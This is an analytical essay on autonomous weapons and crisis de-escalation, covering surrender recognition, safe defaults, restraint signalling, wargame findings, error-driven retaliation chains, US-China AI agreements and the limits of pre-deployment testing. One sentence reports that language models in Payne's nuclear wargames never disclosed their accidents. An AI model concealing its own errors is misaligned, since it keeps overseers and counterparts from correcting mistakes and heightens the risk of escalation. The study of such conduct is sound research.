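Surrender is the clearest way for soldiers to stop fighting, but it also depends on intent. The law of war protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) examines the ethics of using autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender. According to Sparrow, surrendering soldiers intend to stop fighting and come under the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to recognise this intention, and to make it so plain that the enemy would be negligent to miss it.

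The signs of surrender vary with the type of unit. A tank crew turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine can surface with a white flag and its crew on deck. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly recognise the signs that tanks and ships use, but that infantry in a town or jungle would be much harder. In 2015 he expected the problem to last perhaps several decades, partly because computers were poor at recognising objects while moving. Drones with cheap guidance modules now pick out vehicles in combat, so that part of his argument is dated, but a model that recognises raised hands still can't tell whether the surrender is real.

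Faking surrender is illegal, but it would work well against a machine that always accepted surrender. Soldiers could raise their hands when a drone arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. If they surrendered again, the drone's software would have to establish that both surrenders were fake before attacking.

A drone can't take prisoners. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into the attempt, the processing and the completion, and a drone on its own can respond only to the attempt. Sparrow argues that if nobody comes to collect the surrendering soldiers, they would be within their rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Knowing this, both armies might start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

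A machine could alert a person whenever it detects a possible surrender, but that wouldn't help with the surrenders it fails to detect. To catch those, a person would have to approve every attack, which is impossible when the enemy is jamming the link. Sparrow also considers an agreed radio beacon that would signal surrender. Navies and air forces might fit one, but militias probably wouldn't. Machines would still have to recognise other ways of surrendering unless those were no longer valid.

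The risk also depends on how long a weapon operates after launch. Some torpedoes can run for 40 minutes. If one hits a ship that surrendered during that time, Sparrow considers the strike a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a legitimate target at launch. A weapon that searches a wide area for hours is harder to justify, because nobody has checked whether the target it finds has surrendered.

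An army also has to decide how reliable such a weapon must be. Sparrow offers three standards: what soldiers achieve in practice, what they would achieve with every reasonable care, and near perfection. Suppose soldiers in the field miss 10 per cent of surrenders and careful soldiers miss 3 per cent. A machine that misses 5 per cent would save lives but still fall short of what the army expects of its own soldiers.

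### Choosing a lesser action

Once a system has evidence that the other side is easing off, it can respond with small, reversible steps that a commander has authorised in advance, such as slowing down, moving further away or pointing its guns elsewhere. It could also switch off its fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to aim a weapon at it. If the other side turns out to be feinting, the system can undo most of these steps quickly.

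Larger concessions are political decisions. A ceasefire, the release of a captured crew or the end of a blockade commits a whole government and affects allies and voters who had no part in the incident. The other side would also have little reason to trust a promise from software, since the government could disown it the next day. The models in Payne's nuclear games never made a concession, which is worrying for software that advises leaders, because an adviser can propose one. A weapon shouldn't have the power to make such concessions and can only gain time for the people who do.

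### No action is safe by default

When a driverless car's software can't make sense of a situation, the car can usually stop. This may hold up traffic, and a railway crossing is a bad place to do it, but stopping normally reduces the danger. A weapon has no equivalent, because each of the obvious candidates can be disastrous:

- Holding fire can be fatal, as it was on the USS Stark.
- Withdrawing abandons whatever the system was protecting. A drone that flies straight home may also cross a border on the way.
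- Shutting down leaves an armed boat adrift for anyone to tow away.
- Continuing with the last order means acting on a judgment that may be hours old.

An enemy may also be able to choose when a system falls back on its default behavior. If a patrol boat returns to base whenever it loses its radio link, anyone with a jammer can drive it away. If the boat instead gains wider permission to fire when the link fails, jamming could start a battle.

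The right default therefore depends on the mission. A designer can begin by asking what would be lost if the system did nothing for ten minutes. An uncrewed craft mapping the seabed can stop, because very little would be lost. Guns that protect a crewed ship should keep firing at missiles in flight, but at nothing else, because the ship could be lost if they stopped completely.

### Making restraint understood

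Suppose an armed, uncrewed boat doesn't fire when a warship passes close by. Its owner may have ordered it to hold back, its gun may have jammed, or it may have lost its communications link and be waiting for instructions. The warship's captain can't tell which. If the boat is following a policy of restraint, the captain can safely respond in kind, but if it has lost its link, it may behave differently when the link returns. People also tend to assume intention where none exists, according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, so the captain may mistake a jammed gun or a lost link for a deliberate signal.

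Rival navies can observe the position, movement, lights and markings of each other's uncrewed craft, and sometimes their weapons, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The navies can also receive a craft's broadcasts, but they can't readily tell whether a person or software is controlling it, or what its rules of engagement are if someone attacks it or comes too close.

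A system should therefore show restraint in ways that others can observe. Outsiders can't check a claim that the software is set to hold fire, but they can see a boat stay three miles away with its gun pointing astern. CNAS also recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft, including one to show that the owner has lost control. Under the international collision regulations, a crewed ship that can't manoeuvre properly already shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. A navy could misuse such a signal to excuse an aggressive manoeuvre, and if that happened often, others would stop believing the signal.

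A government could tie its hands, in Fearon's sense, by publishing the rules its boats follow, so that breaking them would embarrass it. But if a boat fired when the rules forbade it, the government could blame a malfunction, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove. This makes its promise to follow the rules less binding, and so less reassuring.

### Keeping to it under provocation

One small gesture rarely ends a confrontation, especially if the other side responds with another provocation. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a series of gestures. A government announces a small concession, makes it on schedule and invites the rival to do something similar. It continues for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, and makes larger concessions if the rival reciprocates. It always keeps enough strength to defend itself.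 If attacked, it responds with limited force and then returns to making concessions.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. But the three governments had agreed to hold talks before the announcement, so it was not the only cause of the treaty.

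Software is well suited to parts of de-escalation because it doesn't get tired or angry and can follow a schedule exactly. But it needs a record of what it has offered and a definition of a breach that distinguishes a stray shell from a new attack. Engineers can write both into a rule-based system. A language model is a poor choice for carrying out a commitment if its output for the same input changes from one run to the next.

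Opponents will also provoke the system. CNAS describes "stimulative intelligence", which a navy gathers by forcing an uncrewed craft to react and observing the result. If the craft always holds back, the navy learns that it can harass the craft without consequences. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* argues that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy, yet restraint has to be fairly predictable to reassure anyone. One compromise is to make the small steps and one firm limit predictable, such as shooting down any missile in flight. A person can then decide when repeated harassment calls for a stronger response.

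### When the loss is only a machine

The owner of an uncrewed system can also respond to its loss with more restraint, because nobody was killed. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences, using seven wargames and 28 players with military experience.

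Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. All three MC-12 teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the probability that all three strike recommendations would come from the MC-12 teams was 1 in 35.

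Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. In a survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

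Governments may respond to drone losses more often than these results suggest, because a rival that expects little retaliation has less reason to avoid shooting drones down. Lin-Greenberg reports that another of his wargames showed this effect. Suppose a government retaliates for half of its crewed aircraft losses and a tenth of its drone losses. If rivals shoot down five times as many drones as crewed aircraft, it will retaliate equally often for each.

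People may also react more harshly when a machine kills someone than when a person does. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of an accidental aircraft shootdown by an AI-directed system than of one by a person. They may mainly want to punish the rival for letting a machine make that decision. An uncrewed system could therefore worsen a crisis if it kills someone, even though it could calm one when it is the target.

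Lin-Greenberg's results are compatible with RAND's view that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting de-escalation. People made every decision in his wargames, and the drone was remotely piloted, so he measured how officers react to losing a drone, not how well a machine interprets a crisis. RAND lists its claim among the implications for deterrence, separately from what it learned in its wargame, so it is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

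Feints and false surrenders are hard to recognise, which supports RAND's judgment, but people make serious mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A fair comparison would give officers and software the same encounters, some with sincere gestures and some with feints, and count how often each mistakes one for the other. Until someone does this, it makes sense to put machines in the exposed positions and let people interpret what the other side is doing. With no crew in danger, they can also take longer to decide.

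### A warship that turns away but keeps its radar on

Imagine an armed, unmanned patrol vessel in disputed waters. A foreign warship comes within 12 nautical miles and then turns away at 20 knots, but its fire-control radar is still tracking the vessel. The warship's crew may be preparing to shoot, or they may be nervous and want to be ready to defend themselves while they leave. An attacker gives up little at first by turning away. If the warship's missiles have a range of 60 nautical miles, it will still be able to hit the vessel for almost two and a half hours.

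Suppose the chance of an attack was 10 per cent before the warship turned. Attackers turn away a third as often as other ships do, but they keep their radar on three times as often. If the two cues are independent, they cancel out, and the chance of an attack is still 10 per cent. A system that counted only the radar would estimate the chance at 25 per cent, and one that counted only the turn would estimate it at less than 4 per cent.

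To compare the options, suppose losing the unmanned patrol vessel counts as a harm of 1 and wrongfully attacking the warship counts as 100, because sailors would die and a war might follow. If the warship attacks, the vessel's defences save it half the time, and shooting first would save it three-quarters of the time. Withdrawing leaves the area unwatched, which counts as a harm of 0.2, and doesn't make the vessel any harder to hit. The last column adds a crewed survey ship whose loss counts as 50, and which survives an attack only if the patrol vessel stays and its defence succeeds.

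| Action | Expected cost, vessel alone | Expected cost, guarding the survey ship |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the warship | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| Hold, and shoot only at missiles in flight | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Withdraw | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Hold and call a person | 0.05 or less | 2.55 or less |

Firing is by far the worst choice. With these figures, the threshold for force is above 99 per cent when the vessel is alone and about 89 per cent when it guards the survey ship. The costs are invented, but even when the vessel guards the survey ship, firing would be better than holding only if a wrongful attack cost less than 1.5, barely more than losing one unmanned boat.

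Withdrawing looks better if the patrol vessel's presence alarmed the warship's captain, or if the area no longer needs watching. But withdrawing may teach the captain that aiming a radar at a patrol vessel is enough to drive it away.

Calling a person has almost no downside if the vessel can keep holding and defending itself in the meantime. An officer can find out whether the two governments are already talking, or radio the warship and ask its crew to switch off the radar, perhaps offering to move the vessel back five miles in return. The vessel has no authority to make that offer itself, and it may not have access to the diplomatic news.

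While waiting for an answer, the vessel can take small steps its commander has already approved, such as steering a parallel course and pointing its gun away. It should be able to undo each step before a missile could arrive. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would take about 74 seconds to cover 12 nautical miles. A gun that takes ten seconds to swing back can therefore point away, but a defensive radar that takes two minutes to restart should stay on.

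If the link fails, the vessel should keep holding and show the agreed signal for a loss of control. It can still shoot down missiles, but losing the link shouldn't permit it to fire at the warship, even if the warship turns back.

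## Planning for an opponent that is also automated

The warship in the last example had a crew, so an officer could radio them and ask them to switch off their radar. If software ran the warship too, there might be nobody aboard either vessel to ask. Each system would respond to what the other had just done, so one system's mistake could provoke a real attack from the other.

### How one error becomes a chain

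Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or attack. Each gains by attacking in any single round, but both do better if they keep cooperating than if they keep attacking. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for computer programs that people submitted, and a simple program called tit for tat won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A ship that follows this strategy holds fire until the other ship shoots, then shoots back.

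*Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) points out that tit for tat does badly when players can misinterpret each other's moves. Suppose two automated ships, A and B, both follow it, and B's software mistakes a flare from A for a missile. B fires, and A, now under real attack, fires back. The exchange then continues without any further mistakes, because each shot correctly answers a real one.

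The exchange continues until another error interrupts it, and that error may make matters worse. In each round, one ship is due to fire and the other is due to hold. If the ship due to fire holds by mistake, calm returns. But if the ship due to hold fires by mistake, both have fired, and both will then fire in every round. When the two errors are equally likely, the ships in the long run spend a quarter of their time at peace, half trading alternate shots, and a quarter both firing.

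More reliable equipment doesn't change those proportions. With one error in every 1,000 decisions, each phase lasts about 500 rounds on average. Fewer errors would lengthen both the initial peace and the fighting. These figures are not a forecast, because real ships would run out of missiles and governments would step in. But they illustrate a point Au and Nau make about the game in *Accident or Intention*, that strategies that do well without accidents can do quite badly with them.

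### Forgiving some provocations

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three ways of dealing with such errors. One is generosity, which means answering most provocations but letting some go. A ship following this rule would still shoot down every incoming missile, but it would sometimes not shoot back at the attacker.

Suppose each side ignores one provocation in three, chosen at random. After an error, the chance of a first retaliation is two-thirds, the chance of a second is four-ninths, and so on, which adds up to an average of two retaliations before the exchange ends. The table shows the results for other levels of forgiveness.

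| Provocations each side forgives | Average retaliations after one error | Chance of five or more retaliations | Constant aggressor's attacks that go unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No end until another error | Nearly 100% | None |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 59% | 10% |
| 1 in 4 | 3 | 24% | 25% |
| 1 in 3 | 2 | 13% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 3% | 50% |

Forgiveness helps even if only one side practises it. If A forgives a third of provocations and B forgives none, an error leads to four or five retaliations on average, depending on which ship made the error. So a government can adopt the rule without negotiating with anyone.

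The last column shows the drawback. In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) finds that the strategies that cope best with errors are generally the most forgiving, but are also easier to exploit. A designer can estimate how much forgiveness is safe. Suppose an attacker gains 2 from an unprovoked shot and loses 3 from each retaliation. If the defender forgives a third of provocations, the attacker's expected loss is 2, which cancels its gain. If the defender forgave more often, the attacker would gain on average. If each retaliation hurt the attacker more, the defender could forgive more often, but each mistaken retaliation would also do more damage.

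Forgiving at random keeps an enemy from knowing which attack will go unanswered, but it would be very hard to explain to a crew that had just been hit. A navy would probably prefer to forgive when the damage is slight or the evidence is weak. That is easier to justify, but it lets an enemy learn what it can do without drawing a response.

The calculation also assumes that every reply is the same size. If each reply is 50 per cent heavier than the last, forgiving one in three is no longer enough. Each further reply is two-thirds as likely but one and a half times as damaging, so the total expected damage grows with every reply the ships have the ammunition to make. Making each reply 20 per cent lighter than the provocation works better. All the replies together then do at most four times the damage of the first shot, even if neither side forgives anything. This works only if both systems measure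 damage in roughly the same way, but people who have just been attacked tend to overestimate it.

### Admitting one's own error

Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player that has attacked by mistake accepts the retaliation without striking back. If A's gun fires because of a fault and B shoots back once, A does not fire again and the exchange ends. A contrite player still retaliates every time against a deliberate aggressor. Wu and Axelrod find that generosity is highly effective against players that have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have adapted.

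The third strategy, called Pavlov, changes its move whenever the last round went badly. After one mistaken shot, both ships fire in the next round, do badly and then stop. But against a constant aggressor, Pavlov alternates between holding and firing, so half of the attacks go unanswered.

Contrition works only if a player knows that the error was its own. In Wu and Axelrod's study, errors occur when a player carries out its choice, as when a gun fires although the software chose to hold. The ship's own records would reveal that kind of error, but not a misreading. When B mistakes A's flare for a missile and fires, B's records show a correct response to an attack, so B isn't contrite when A fires back. A knows that it didn't start the fight, so it isn't contrite either, and both ships act as they would without the rule.

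Contrition mostly helps with accidental escalation from malfunctions, because a side that misreads an attack doesn't know it has made an error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were under attack, and so did the captain of the Vincennes. People can correct a misreading later by comparing recordings, but by then an automated exchange may have gone through several rounds. Knowing about the error isn't always enough either, since the models in Payne's nuclear games never disclosed their accidents.

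Au and Nau describe a method for judging whether an opponent's unusual move was an accident. If a ship has held fire in 500 similar encounters, a single shot from it is more likely to be an accident than a shot from a ship that fires often. But an enemy could build up such a record on purpose, and a system that relied on it might classify the enemy's first attack as an accident.

### Flash wars and trading halts

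Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so fast that fighting begins or spreads before people can intervene. He compares it to the "flash crash" of the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, an investment firm's program began selling stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the firm's program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. Then the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Shares on other exchanges kept trading, some for a cent and some for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

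The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can produce an outcome none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about the speed of a war, because missiles take time to arrive. If each missile takes 100 seconds, ten replies between two ships would take almost 17 minutes. Jamming, radar locks and cyberattacks need no flight time, so a very fast chain of replies would probably begin with them and slow down once the first missile was in the air. But nobody can cancel a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled trades.

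CSIS doubts that flash wars are likely, though it doesn't rule them out. It argues that software that learns from past events will treat war as rare, and that senior leaders are unlikely to hand over every decision in a crisis. The first argument fails for models whose developers trained them on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts and never corrected for how rare hostile contacts are. The second is probably true, but a flash war could start without leaders handing over every decision. Two captains who have switched their ships to automatic would be enough, if that mode allows the ships to return fire.

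A financial exchange can halt all trading because every buyer and seller must trade through it. Enemies have no such institution. They could agree that, after any exchange of fire, automated systems on both sides will stop shooting at ships and launchers for ten minutes. But the side that fires last before the pause would avoid an immediate automated response, so each side has a reason to shoot as the pause approaches. They would also need to agree on whether an exchange of fire had taken place, and in the flare example, A and B would give different accounts of how it began.

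A navy can also slow a chain of retaliation on its own by automating only interception and having a person approve each counterattack. The chain can then move no faster than that person does, even if the opponent's counterattacks are automatic. A cap on the number of engagements works like a trading halt if the opponent is only returning fire. If the opponent is carrying out a planned attack, the cap may prevent the defender from destroying a launcher before it fires again.

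### When the rival's AI is unknown

A government may not know how much of its rival's force is automated. CSIS studied how people respond to that uncertainty in two wargames in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised Green, a nuclear-armed state. Green's ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Some players received intelligence about Purple's AI, while the others knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was. Everything else was the same for both groups. Purple followed a script and grew more aggressive in each of three rounds.

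In the first round, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly in overall severity, but the groups chose different kinds of signal. The informed players chose the mildest options ten times and the uninformed players four times. Medium-strength options made up 36 per cent of the informed players' choices and 60 per cent of the uninformed players' choices. The informed players expected Purple's software to detect weak signals, while the uninformed players used stronger signals to find out what Purple could do.

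By the third round, Purple had attacked Green's airfields and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. The informed players chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out. The uninformed players chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response and described it as "escalating to de-escalate". The two groups' estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly.

If real governments behave this way, a state that hides everything about its military AI may provoke a heavier attack than one that reveals some details. A government could reveal which decisions humans make, rather than the AI, while keeping secret the cut-offs that an enemy could exploit.

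The evidence for this is thin. With about 15 players in each group, the wargames could easily have missed real differences, so the lack of a significant effect on nuclear risk isn't very reassuring. Purple also escalated regardless of what Green did, so the games show what people expect of an automated rival but not whether restraint would have led one to de-escalate.

The players also discussed which parts of Purple's network to attack. Some informed players wanted to disrupt the systems that support decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Some uninformed players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data. CSIS adds that blinding a rival could trigger a system like the Soviet Dead Hand, and recommends agreements covering attacks on the networks that nuclear powers use to make decisions. A ban could prevent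 some of these dangers, but compliance would be hard to check. A government can often detect an intruder in its network but may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

### Rules for encounters between machines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after a series of dangerous encounters between their navies. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, required agreed signals, and had the navies meet every year to review what had happened. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft in 2021.

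Such an agreement could keep a chain from starting. It could set a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels, ban them from pointing fire-control radar at each other, and require a signal when an owner loses control of one. If it also set rules for when ships may launch flares, and both programs included them, B would be less likely to mistake A's flare for a missile.

Compliance would be easier to check than with most other measures, because the agreement would regulate what a vessel does, which both navies can record without inspecting each other's software. At the yearly meeting, they could compare radar recordings of a disputed encounter, although a government could still blame a deliberate breach on a malfunction. The agreement would also do little to stop a navy that wanted to harass its rival, especially if only an uncrewed boat was at risk.

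### Human control of major decisions

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement itself rules out a computer that launches by itself, like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian scenario, but not an AI warning system that gives a president a false alarm and a few minutes to respond.

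Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures to verify an agreement not to automate them. Deterrence gives neither a reason to cheat, because automation kept secret would deter nobody. But a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would still have a reason, since automated launches would let it retaliate without them.

According to the American side, Xi and Donald Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a person, which is much narrower. A drone boat returning fire is hardly a major operation, so under that version two automated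 ships could exchange shots for a long time without breaking the agreement.

The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to always keep AI under human control. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Without a definition of "major" or "involved", nobody could say whether either side had broken the agreement.

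### A channel for AI incidents

Two months earlier, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments had announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the White House called them "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that the White House set no date for the channel to open, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

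Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with civilian systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

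A call between officials would probably come too late for the two ships, though it could stop a misunderstanding that unfolds over hours. If each reply takes 100 seconds and officials need ten minutes to reach each other, the ships could exchange six replies first. But if each side forgave one provocation in three, more than 90 per cent of these chains of replies would end before officials could speak. The call would then mostly help prevent a second fight, since each government could explain what its ship had seen.

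A government can test whether the other side answers the channel at any hour, but it can't easily check whether the other side reports everything it should. An attacker could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate strike as an accident. The two sides could make false explanations harder by agreeing to send recordings with each explanation, but the recordings would reveal something about their sensors.

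At the summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A military line could be more useful in armed encounters than the AI safety channel, because officers on it could order a ship to stand down, which the staff of an AI safety office presumably could not.

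### The UN weapons convention

The broadest talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

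The experts can start from the elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference, although they left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out that any one state can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus. The 100 countries could write their own treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the three opponents, whose armed forces are among the most likely to use such weapons.

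The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could remove some of the systems most likely to misread an opponent. It would do less to prevent escalation between two predictable systems that match each other's actions, because that danger comes from how they interact. Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate would help more, since they reduce how often such systems meet.

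Inspecting a weapon before use would not reliably show how autonomously it will operate, because its owner can change that with a software update. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a weapon did from its wreckage, as Ukrainian officers tried to do in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require states to keep records of each attack and hand them over after a disputed one, but a state that had broken the rules would have a strong incentive to claim that the records were lost.

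## Verifying restraint and stand-down before use

Before a navy sends an armed, uncrewed vessel to sea, it needs evidence that the vessel will hold fire when it should and stop when ordered to, because records of an attack help investigators only after a weapon has fired. Testers can get strong evidence for some of this behavior, but no test can settle the rest, because nobody can write down precisely enough what the vessel should do.

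### Claims a tester can check

If a contractor claims that the vessel never fires at anything outside a marked area, a tester can compare the position of every target with the boundary and count the violations.

The contractor may also claim that the vessel stops firing within two seconds of a command, but this claim needs more careful specification. If the two seconds start when an officer gives the order, an enemy can make the claim false by jamming the radio link. If they start when the vessel receives the order, a tester can check the claim, but it doesn't cover an order that never arrives. The specification must also state what happens to missiles already in flight. Permission to fire that expires at a fixed time ends even under jamming, though this depends on the vessel's clock.

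The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends using System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find out what else to check. For each command, engineers ask what could go wrong if it is not given, is given at the wrong moment, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts too long or ends too soon. For example, a stand-down in the middle of a missile raid could leave a ship undefended and lead to its sinking, and a stand-down that lapses after ten minutes could restart a fight that both sides thought was over.

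The guidebook describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the test flights. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the procedures for passing control between the software and a person were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to hand the aircraft back safely might have been unsafe. This is only one case, but it suggests a stand-down needs its own analysis even when a system has passed every required review.

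### Claims nobody can fully specify

To check the claim "the vessel judges intent correctly", testers would have to know the true intent in every encounter, and a foreign captain may not even have decided what to do yet. To check "the vessel recognises an offer to stop fighting", they would need a list of everything that counts as an offer. A short list would miss some sincere offers, while a list that included every pause in the shooting would also include pauses to reload.

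The Department of Defense illustrates the problem with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. A rule that the arm must not touch objects also forbids it from grasping the tool. A list of objects to avoid leaves out anything that enters the workspace later. If the engineers delete the requirement as untestable, the designer no longer knows what the arm should do. People usually fill in the same gaps in their own orders without being told.

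A contractor can sometimes replace a vague claim with a narrower, testable one, such as "the vessel stops firing within two seconds of detecting any of five agreed surrender signals". But a vessel that passes the test may still fail to recognise a sixth signal, so a buyer shouldn't accept the result as proof that it recognises surrender in general.

### How many clean trials it takes

Even when testers can check a claim, they may need a huge number of trials if failures are rare. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

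The table applies this rule to a fleet that has 10,000 encounters a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Wrongful engagements by the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 every 100 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 every 2.7 years |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would give this fleet an average of one wrongful engagement a day. At 20 live encounters a day, testers would need just over four years to stage 30,000. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

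A gun that never fires would pass every test involving a harmless ship, so the tester also needs trials with real attacks and trials in which the order to stop comes during an engagement.

### Why clean trials can mislead

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble what the system will meet in use. Neither assumption is safe.

Suppose a tester runs 100 simulated crises 300 times each and sees no failures. If each crisis always ends the same way, the 30,000 runs amount to 100 independent trials, enough to rule out only a failure rate above 3 per cent. Even if the correlation between runs of the same crisis is just 0.1, the usual statistical correction reduces the 30,000 runs to the equivalent of about 970, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 320.

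*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* bases its statistics on the 151 scenarios instead of the individual responses, because answers to the same scenario are correlated. Claude never chose nuclear use in the 76 escalation scenarios, but if each scenario counts as one trial, it might still do so in up to 4 per cent of similar scenarios. Even that figure assumes that future crises will resemble the ones two specialists wrote. Repeating each question was worthwhile because the models often gave contradictory answers, but repetition can't show how a model handles a new kind of crisis.

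Testers also cannot try every situation. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces could combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers can miss even a well-known condition. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. A vessel whose permission to fire expires at a set time could have a similar fault.

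Combinatorial testing, which chooses trials to cover combinations of conditions systematically, helps with part of this problem. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a million ways, but a well-chosen set of around ten trials can include every pair of settings. Those trials would expose a fault that depends on two conditions but could miss one that depends on four. Four conditions were present when the USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, as aircraft were returning and the ship's identification system, data link and radar coverage were all impaired.

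Simulated opponents are simpler than real ones because someone has to program them. If a programmer makes every simulated captain leave after a radio warning, warnings will always seem to work. A real captain may be exhausted, under orders to stay, or convinced that the warning is a bluff. Engineers can improve a radar simulation by comparing it with thousands of real radar readings, but they have no comparable record of crises, which are rare and differ greatly from one another. A simulation based on the Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have been little help in preparing for the situation in which Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down in 1988.

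An enemy makes the statistics even less reliable. A fault might appear only when two decoys cross in front of a low sun, which happens by chance in one encounter in a million. Testing with 30,000 random trials would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. But an enemy who discovered the fault could create those conditions on purpose, raising the failure rate from one in a million to nearly 100 per cent. The 3/n rule can't account for this because the enemy doesn't choose encounters at random.

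### Why restraint is harder to score than accuracy

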